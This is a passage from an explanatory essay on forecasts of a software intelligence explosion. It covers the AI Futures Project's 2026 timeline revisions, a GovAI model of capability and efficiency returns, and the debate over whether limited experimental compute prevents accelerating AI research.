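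Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, made a similar adjustment to the results from his own inputs, shifting probability toward faster outcomes. His median for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was about a year and a half. Lifland's was about two years, compared with five in the median simulation using his inputs. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on dates, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more than any evidence likely to appear within a year.

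### Does an early start mean a fast explosion?

In the model, runs that automate coding early also tend to have stronger feedback afterwards. The project checked this with the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone from *AI 2027*. A superhuman coder is AI that gives a company 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as the best one and 30 times as fast. Feedback is at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

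(A second 38% in the same document is easy to confuse with the share of runs that have a singularity. It is the probability that getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than the older model's median.)

Part of the link comes from inputs that affect both stages. For example, if automation speeds up research a lot, it does so both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. The project also built in some of the link by assuming that AI that learns coding quickly tends to acquire research taste quickly. That assumption is plausible, but it means the simulations aren't independent evidence that early automation and fast progress go together.

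Kokotajlo isn't sure that later takeoffs are slower. Part of him thinks that a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. The first methods to automate research are also likely to waste compute, which leaves a lot of room for quick improvement. If he is right, these effects could cancel out whatever slows later takeoffs, or even make later takeoffs faster. The link between timing and speed matters for any forecast with a deadline, because a forecaster who multiplies the probability of early automation by an average probability of fast progress is assuming that the two are independent.

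The model's complexity makes such questions hard to settle. It has 33 inputs, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8. METR mainly criticizes the input that controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Changing that input can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. This is a serious problem for the predicted dates, but less so for the 26% and the 43%, which concern how long later progress takes once the Automated Coder arrives. They are still somewhat affected, because an earlier arrival is linked to faster progress afterward.

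### Revisions during 2026

The forecasters moved their dates forward twice before November. These are their medians for the Automated Coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the April revision after AI progress in coding was faster than the group had expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered this to one year. Their median dates for TED-AI became about a year and a half earlier, and small changes to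 Kokotajlo's other inputs made his forecast takeoff slightly faster.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two alternatives to the time horizon that the group had found by August. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that the gain doubled every five months. If an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, the gain has to reach 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which partly answers METR's complaint.

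Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030.

The August version also changed the takeoff part of the model so that software improvements have an effect only after the company has trained a new AI that uses them. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Ord's objection to Forethought's simulation concerned the same delay. Lifland's 26% and 30% predate this change, so they are probably a little high, considering this change alone.

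Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their simulations, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. Their estimate put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

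On 10 November everyone who wrote the update said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Such an AI must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so they all now expect automated coding by the end of 2027, which replaces the August medians. Their probabilities of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

These forecasts imply a fast takeoff. If TED-AI comes only after a Superhuman AI Researcher, each author must give at least a 35% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, given that a Superhuman AI Researcher does. The gap between them would then usually be less than a year. But TED-AI only has to match top experts, so this figure is not a new estimate of the time to superintelligence.

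Several simple extrapolations support the new dates. Extending the recent improvement in research taste linearly gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, and the other simple methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date, a median of February 2027 across only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times. In the median run of that group, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. With Kokotajlo's inputs from December 2025, AI reached that level around May 2030.

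The February date is the least trustworthy of these. The model gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance before it happened, so the model is probably wrong somewhere, and discarding most of the runs doesn't fix that. The remaining runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the AI Futures Project also required AI to have been speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. The group is still looking for what went wrong and calls its analysis highly preliminary.

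In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report because they paid too little attention to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace.

The November probabilities are all conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development substantially, much as the August ones were conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the announcement a step in the right direction and argues for pausing AI research and development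 as soon as possible. The project's forecasters estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

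## An estimate that does not assume full automation

Forethought's simulation starts when AI can do all of a company's research, and the AI Futures Project counts from when it can do all of the coding. In October 2026 Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, published a model that requires neither milestone. In it, AI takes over more and more research tasks but never all of them, and the result depends on how fast this happens. With human staff and the stock of chips held constant, progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the model's random runs.

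### Capability and efficiency

The model treats AI research as a continuous range of tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing power.

These definitions differ a little from everyday use. If AI goes from writing passable code to writing excellent code at the same cost, the improvement counts as efficiency, because AI could already do the task. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a task that used to need a person.

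The distinction partly addresses the complaint that simpler models treat enough first-year students as equal to one leading researcher. In this model, extra copies of a weak AI can't do tasks that are beyond it. Within a single task, though, more copies can still make up for lower ability, and Tadepalli concedes that the objection applies there.

Progress on one task can only partly replace progress on another, and $\sigma$ (sigma) measures how far it can. When $\sigma$ is zero, research goes only as fast as its slowest task. When $\sigma$ is closer to one, plenty of work on some tasks partly makes up for too little on others.

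Write $L$ for human labour, $X$ for AI labour measured in equivalent researchers, and $H$ for the share of tasks that only people can do. Research capacity $R$ then has two ceilings:

$$R\le L+X\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\le\frac{L}{H^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

The ceiling on the left is the total supply of labour, and the one on the right is the most research a company could do with unlimited AI labour. If $\sigma$ is zero and people are needed for only a tenth of the tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as many people, so research can go at most ten times as fast. A higher $\sigma$ raises this ceiling.

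The table shows research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do without AI. The values come from the model's equation with $\sigma = 0.61$, Tadepalli's central value.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour nine times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 10 | about 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour gives less than a sixfold gain, because progress is limited by the people doing the other half. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If the supply of AI labour is fixed instead, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% gives no gain, because the same chips have to cover more tasks and people go back to helping with work that AI could do.

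### The two conditions

AI labour and the human-only share both depend on the level of AI technology, $A$, which plays the part that software $S$ played in the earlier equations. Tadepalli assumes that

$$X\propto A^{\eta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H=A^{-\mu}$$

so a 1% rise in technology increases AI labour by $\eta$ (eta) per cent and shrinks the human-only share by $\mu$ (mu) per cent. The law of motion is the familiar one, with growth in technology proportional to $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. As before, $\lambda$ captures duplicated effort and $\beta$ captures ideas getting harder to find.

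As technology advances, the total supply of labour eventually grows like $A^{\eta}$ and the human bottleneck loosens like $A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$. Putting each into the law of motion shows what acceleration requires:

$$\lambda\eta>\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda\mu>(1-\sigma)\beta$$

If the efficiency condition on the left fails, the AI workforce grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the capability condition on the right fails, the remaining human work limits progress. Dividing the left side of each inequality by its right side gives an efficiency return, $r_E=\lambda\eta/\beta$, and a capability return, $r_C=\lambda\mu/((1-\sigma)\beta)$. An explosion requires both returns to exceed one, and the lower one determines the pace of progress in the long run. The efficiency return is Forethought's $r$, applied to the cost of running AI.

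$H$ approaches zero but never reaches it, so an explosion doesn't require full automation. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

However, the human-only share might stop shrinking. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over the tasks that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. If that work were permanently 5% of research, an explosion would be impossible in the model. Research capacity could still rise about 2,000-fold before reaching its ceiling if $\sigma$ is 0.61, but only 20-fold if $\sigma$ is zero.

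### The efficiency return

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure $\eta$, $\mu$ or $\beta$ separately. But if research input and technology have both been growing steadily, the efficiency return, like $r$, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

For research input Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, about 2.4-fold a year. As a continuous growth rate that is 0.86. Efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates:

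| Evidence | Weight | Growth rate | Return using this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running AI at a fixed score on science questions | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image recognition | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | | 0.92 | 1.07 |

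A return of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing. A return 7% lower would not be enough.

The price estimate has half the weight because the model uses the cost of running AI, and the other three sources concern the cost of training it. The estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from April 2024 to November 2025. The paper used AI models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. With the effect of cheaper chips removed, the cost fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8.

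That figure rests on 35 data points, all for models that offered the best performance for their price when they appeared. When Gundlach and colleagues included every downloadable model, the adjusted cost rose slightly. For the best-value models of all kinds on a mathematics test, it fell 8.2-fold a year. (They also took chip costs to be falling by 30% a year, but the title of their source has performance per dollar *rising* by 30%, which is a 23% fall in cost. Correcting this would raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.12.)

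Prices have fallen much faster on some measures. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given benchmark score had dropped 13-fold a year since 2023. That rate would give an efficiency return of 3 if used directly. But it is based on raw prices, so it also reflects cheaper chips and changes in profit margins. It may also reflect spending more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, which a company couldn't keep doing with a fixed stock of chips. Some of that effect may remain in the 3.2-fold figure too, because Gundlach and colleagues count distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) as algorithmic progress.

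The low estimate of 0.09 leaves out every innovation that helps more in larger training runs. That seems too strict, since a company that already trains at large scale would still benefit from a new innovation of this kind. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that such innovations inflate estimates of $r$, but probably not by much. He guesses that companies compare new algorithms with old ones every few months, which leaves little time for their training runs to grow between comparisons.

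Even a correction that is "not much" may matter when the return is 1.07. In Davidson's illustration, a company measures a gain of about 3.3-fold, but the gain would have been 2.5-fold without the larger training run. His numbers are made up, but applying a correction of that size to the whole estimate would reduce the return to about 0.8.

The return also depends on the choice of research input. If the input includes the computing power used for experiments, it grows at about 1.15 a year and the return falls to 0.80. If the input is the number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector, it grows by only 23% a year and the return is above 4. Tadepalli uses the first input as the upper end of the range and leaves out the second.

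### From time horizons to a capability return

No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore infers the growth of AI capability from METR's time horizon, measured here as the length of task that an AI completes half the time.

After adding more tasks to its test in January, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Larger training runs caused some of that growth. Tadepalli attributes about 46% of the total growth to software.

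Converting a longer horizon into a larger share of research requires strong assumptions. One is that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, so the human-only share is the fraction of research hours that people spend on longer tasks. Tadepalli estimates this fraction from 96 of METR's tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Above four hours, the share of hours in tasks longer than $T$ falls roughly in proportion to $T^{-1.31}$. Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the human-only share by $2^{-1.31}$, or about 0.4, so AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining work.

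The capability return multiplies $k$ by the software share and the horizon's growth rate, then divides by $1-\sigma$ and the growth of research input:

$$r_C=\frac{1.31\times0.458\times1.93}{0.39\times0.86}\approx3.45$$

This is far enough above one that a large error in any single input would not bring it below one. Tadepalli's lowest value for $k$, 0.52, would give 1.37, and setting $\sigma$ to zero would give 1.35. Making both changes would give 0.53, however. Neither input is well known. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for AI research, so the value of 0.61 comes from an economic model of automation. The value of 1.31 for $k$ depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours.

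The longest of those took people 18.5 hours. METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A sustained explosion needs the same pattern to hold for tasks that take weeks, months and eventually years, and there are no data on tasks that long. The measurement problem is getting worse, according to a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

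The growth rate of the horizon is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% no matter how the analysis handled uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, which would raise the capability return to about 5.

But a steady doubling time needn't mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimates GPT-4's time horizon at under four minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at over five hours. The trend since 2023 therefore includes the easier range, and some of the rapid growth may not continue.

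METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of the METR trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times too long. A constant gap wouldn't affect the capability return, which depends only on growth, but Naam also thinks the gap is widening, which would affect it. Even so, with the other inputs at their central values, the return would fall to one only if the horizon's doubling time rose to about 450 days.

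Anthropic's figures on its own research, which Chan and colleagues cite, allow a rough check that doesn't use time horizons. The share of work that still needed more than high-level supervision fell from 99% to 74% in five months of 2026, a rate of about 0.70 a year. The METR-based calculation implies a rate of 2.5 before removing the effect of larger training runs. Putting 0.70 into the formula gives a capability return of about 0.95. This is a reason for less confidence in the estimate of 3.45, though a weak one, because it rests on two data points from one company and the human share may fall slowly at first and faster later.

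### What happens in the simulation

The efficiency return was above one in 56% of Tadepalli's random draws, and the capability return was above one in 85%. Both were above one in 49% of draws, and only these count as an explosion. Only the capability return was above one in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

The typical capability return in these draws is 2.0, below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for $k$ and $\sigma$ extend further down than up. The efficiency return is still the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Learning the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in essentially none of the slowest fifth.

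The 37% may include some runs in which progress speeds up dramatically for a time. While human work is the main bottleneck, rapid gains in capability can accelerate progress until the shortage of AI labour becomes the main bottleneck. Tadepalli counts only self-sustaining acceleration as a software intelligence explosion.

If AI could do every task from the start, only the efficiency condition would matter, and the share would be 56% instead of 49%. That is almost the same as the 58% of Forethought's draws that start with $r$ above one. (Tadepalli considers the model unsuited to full automation, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

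The model leaves out the computing power companies need for training new systems and running experiments. It also sets no limit on how good software can get and holds both returns constant. In Forethought's simulation, $r$ falls as software improves, and a return that starts at 1.07 would need to fall only slightly to drop below 1.

Another omission shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. The model treats an AI that chooses experiments better than any human as only more efficient at that one task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, the kind the AI Futures Project takes most seriously.

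### A share of simulations and a degree of belief

The 49% is the share of sampled combinations of six numbers that satisfied two inequalities, so Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability.

The two can differ. Both returns are above one at the central values, so the share would be 100% if those values were certain. If efficiency growth were 7% lower and equally certain, the share would be zero. Where the share falls between zero and 100% depends on the width and position of the ranges.

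Some of the ranges reflect statistical uncertainty, such as the one for the horizon's growth, which comes from METR's confidence interval. Others only span the values that researchers have used. For example, the simulation treats every value of $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely, but nobody has evidence that 0.1 is as likely as 0.6. The weights on the four efficiency estimates are also a judgement. A reader who thinks the estimate of 0.09 measures the wrong thing can drop it, which raises the share of draws with an efficiency return above one from 56% to roughly 70%.

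The finding that efficiency matters most also depends partly on these choices. Research input accounts for only 11% of the variance, but the range used for it excludes the sector-wide staff figure, which would have quadrupled the return.

Doubt about the equations comes on top of this. Suppose a reader accepts the input ranges and gives a probability $q$ to the model being right about what decides the outcome. If $p$ is the reader's probability of an explosion in case the model is wrong, the overall probability is

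$$0.49q+p(1-q)$$

With $q$ at 0.6, someone who thinks the most likely mistake is a missing bottleneck might set $p$ at 0.2 and get 37%. Someone more worried about the missing research taste might set $p$ at 0.7 and get 57%.

A share of simulations can serve as a person's probability when the ranges and weights match that person's beliefs and the person expects the model's omissions to roughly cancel out. Even then, it applies only to the event the model describes, which here has no time limit. Tadepalli argues that such noisy data can't support a precise probability, even if the model is taken literally. The data could still support a rough one. Davidson and Houlden converted the shares from their simulations into probabilities of their own, as did Lifland, but Tadepalli has not published such a figure.

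## The case that limited compute prevents an explosion

Tadepalli's 49% leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, and sceptics think a shortage of it would stop an explosion. Researchers usually can't tell whether a new algorithm works until they test it, and tests need chips. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce many times over while the stock of chips stayed the same.

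AI researchers could use those chips better than people do, by designing better experiments and stopping failed ones early. Sceptics answer that these savings eventually run out. Ideas keep getting harder to find, they argue, so each advance then takes more experiments than the last, and progress on the same chips slows down. Davidson, who disagrees with the sceptics, presents their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

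Erdil and Barnett made the sceptical case in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. If research effort were all that mattered, they would consider an explosion about as likely as not. But they think progress probably also needs data from experiments, for three reasons:

- Of the software fields with data, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year.
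- In American manufacturing, extra labour is a poor replacement for missing equipment.
- Programming tools have automated much of the work of research for decades without causing any dramatic acceleration.

They call an explosion with a fixed supply of chips an "unlikely outcome", but say the evidence is low quality. The first reason is weak, because an investment boom would speed up both compute growth and software progress even if neither depended on the other. The third is less convincing now, given METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing at the time, so the estimate is weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

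In Epoch AI's *The case for multi decade AI timelines*, Erdil still gave experimental compute and real-world data as the main reasons for rejecting a software-only explosion.

### How well labour can replace compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers. The elasticity is about 0.5 if companies respond by using about 5% more compute per researcher, and about 2 if they use about 20% more.

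An elasticity below one makes the inputs complements, like taxis and drivers. A firm with ten taxis gains little from its hundredth driver. An elasticity above one makes the inputs substitutes, so enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other.

The standard formula combines compute for experiments $C$ and labour $L$ into research input $R$:

$$R=\left(\gamma C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

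Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. (Tadepalli's $\sigma$ instead measures substitution between research tasks.) When $\sigma = 1$, the formula becomes $C^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, the form in Forethought's simulation.

If $\sigma$ is below one, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research input has a ceiling. Davidson calculated these ceilings with equal weights on labour and compute. The last column uses the same formula with a weight of two thirds on compute.

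| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 1/2 | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in manufacturing. If the same value applies to researchers and compute in AI research, and the two are weighted equally, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would make software progress only about six times as fast with compute held fixed.

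Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion on fixed chips requires in each case. In terms of $\lambda$ (duplicated effort) and $\beta$ (ideas getting harder to find), their conditions are:

| Elasticity | An explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Below one | $\beta<0$ |
| Equal to one | $(1-\gamma)\lambda>\beta$ |
| Above one | $\lambda>\beta$ |

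When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above one, labour can eventually replace compute, so the usual condition applies and $\lambda/\beta$ must exceed one. At exactly one, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its weight. Below one, limited compute caps research input, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then also produce an explosion.

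### What AI companies' spending suggests

To estimate the elasticity for AI research, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. If compute per employee rises by more than 1% when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity is above one.

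This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But a researcher in 2024 may have needed far more compute than one in 2014 simply because the leading models were far larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs:

$$E=x\,\frac{C}{C_{\text{train}}}$$

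$C_{\text{train}}$ is the compute for those training runs, and $x$ reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, $x$ is 1,000. In this version, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

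The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the input is compute, they shifted towards something that was getting cheaper, as they would with a substitute, but if the input is full-size experiments, they spent more on something they couldn't do without as its price rose.

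The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes $C/C_{\text{train}}$ the same for every company in every year. Because the number of experiments doesn't vary in the second version, its estimate depends on how the number of employees changed with prices. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

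The evidence for substitution is weaker than Whitfill and Wu imply when they say their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate to 1.49 (standard error 0.67). Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which is below one and so no longer indicates substitution. The second version gives an elasticity near or below zero in all these checks.

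The disagreement matters because AI progress on fixed chips doesn't allow more full-size experiments. The largest training run can't use more physical compute, and more efficient algorithms improve the experiments and the leading model alike. An explosion would then require AI researchers to learn more from small experiments, which would raise $x$.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on how well small experiments predict what works in the largest models. Small experiments may be a poor guide, but researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs, and more research could improve those predictions.

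### Cutting the returns by three

Even an elasticity of one, which imposes no ceiling, may be low enough to prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill showed this for Epoch AI in 2025. They estimated $\lambda/\beta$ from the pace of software progress and the number of published research papers, with central estimates of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

They used papers as a measure of all research input, so these figures apply when labour and compute grow together. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour grows. In a competitive market, a company's spending on each input should reflect how much that input contributes. In 2024 OpenAI spent about \$700 million on salaries and \$1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Compute's share rises to about 75% if you count only research staff, include their shares in the company, and use a broader definition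 of research spending. Ho and Whitfill took the average of the two estimates, about two thirds.

A 1% increase in labour alone then raises research input by only a third of a per cent. That cuts the returns by a factor of three:

$$\frac{1.89}{3}=0.63\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1.26}{3}=0.42$$

Both figures are well below one. For the language-model figure to stay above one, compute's share would have to be less than 47%, which is below even the simple estimate from OpenAI's budget. However, a budget share measures an input's contribution only if the company can buy as much of that input as it wants. If OpenAI wants to hire more top researchers at current salaries but can't find them, labour contributes more than its share of spending.

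Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research. It misses ideas that language-model researchers borrow from other fields, for example. As an alternative, Ho and Whitfill collected growth rates for OpenAI's compute (1.3 a year), its staff (0.85) and software progress (1.1). Weighting the first two by their shares of spending gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85}\approx0.96$$

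or about 0.32 on fixed chips. This method has the opposite problem, because it leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI could use. If total research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true returns are higher.

The pace of software progress is another weak point. A growth rate of 1.1 means the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, now thinks the fall is closer to tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. That would roughly double the returns, raising the language-model figure to about 4 before the compute adjustment and 1.3 after it, just enough for an explosion. The figure from OpenAI's data would still be too low, at about 0.7.

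Ho nevertheless became less confident in an explosion, because much of this progress may have come from using more compute for training. In one comparison, a modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. Existing estimates of the returns attribute the whole gain to research.

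### Two quantities called r

Ho and Whitfill's $r$ is $\lambda/\beta$, the return to labour and compute together. Forethought's $r$ is $\alpha\lambda/\beta$, the return to labour alone, where $\alpha$ is the weight on labour. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a reduction for fixed compute, so dividing it by three would adjust for fixed compute twice.

The mistake is easy to make because papers often list the figures together. For example, Tadepalli's table of published returns lists 1.89, 1.26 and Forethought's 1.2 in the same column. With fixed chips, the figures to compare with 1.2 are 0.63 and 0.42.

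To illustrate how much this matters, suppose the true value of $r$ lies between one third and three times the median, with the same distribution as in Forethought's simulation.

| Source of the median | $r$ for labour and compute | Share above one | $r$ for labour alone | Share above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 79% | 0.63 | 29% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 61% | 0.42 | 11% |
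| Forethought | – | – | 1.2 | 58% |

These shares show that the compute adjustment alone can move the language-model case from probable to improbable, though they aren't anyone's published probabilities. Ho and Whitfill's own range is narrower, and dividing its upper end of 3.21 by three gives only 1.07.

Forethought disagrees with Ho and Whitfill about the size of the adjustment for fixed compute. Forethought reduced $r$ by only a quarter, from about 4 to 3. Its simulation gives labour a weight of a half, which by Ho and Whitfill's method would cut $r$ in half. If Forethought had halved $r$ instead and changed nothing else, its chain of adjustments would end at about 0.8 rather than 1.2. If it had divided $r$ by three, the chain would end at about 0.5.

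### Davidson's replies

Davidson first replies that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Most studies measure effects within about a year, which gives factories little time to reorganise around extra workers. Over longer periods the elasticity looks closer to one, and fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks to reorganise. The studies also cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten.

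The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

These are good reasons to distrust the 0.7, but they don't show that the number is higher. Whitfill and Wu's later estimates come from AI companies, and one of them is far below 0.7.

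Davidson also thinks the ceilings are implausibly low. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could make progress at least 10 times as fast, and probably 30, because they could improve every part of the system, find much better ideas and do more with small experiments. He therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute probably wouldn't block the early stages of an explosion. His argument depends on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low ceiling.

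Acceleration can also stop long before progress reaches the ceiling, because it depends on how much the next bit of labour adds. Forethought's simulation begins after labour has grown 900-fold. At that point, with equal weights, another 1% of labour still adds 0.5% to research input if the elasticity is one, but only 0.2% if it is 0.83. In that case, an $r$ of 1.2 would become about 0.5, so progress would slow down from the start, even though research input would already be ten times its original level.

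Erdil and Barnett claim that an elasticity of 0.7 would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. This puzzled Davidson, but the same calculation makes sense of it. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it falls below one once labour has a little more than doubled.

His strongest reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run both twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both doubles the total research input, whatever the elasticity is. The condition for an explosion is then $\lambda/\beta>1$ again, and there is no reason to divide 1.89 by three.

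But this works only if experiments on models of a given ability stay useful as the best models improve, and if the compute needed for experiments falls as quickly as the compute needed to run AI researchers. Experiments mostly involve training models, while running AI researchers means running models that are already trained, and the efficiency of training and of running models may improve at different rates.

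A company might avoid part of the compute problem by reducing the compute its AI needs to run before making it smarter. It could keep testing models of the same ability until it could run a much larger AI workforce, then use that workforce to look for ways to build a better model. The compute problem would return at that point, but the company would have far more AI researchers working on it.

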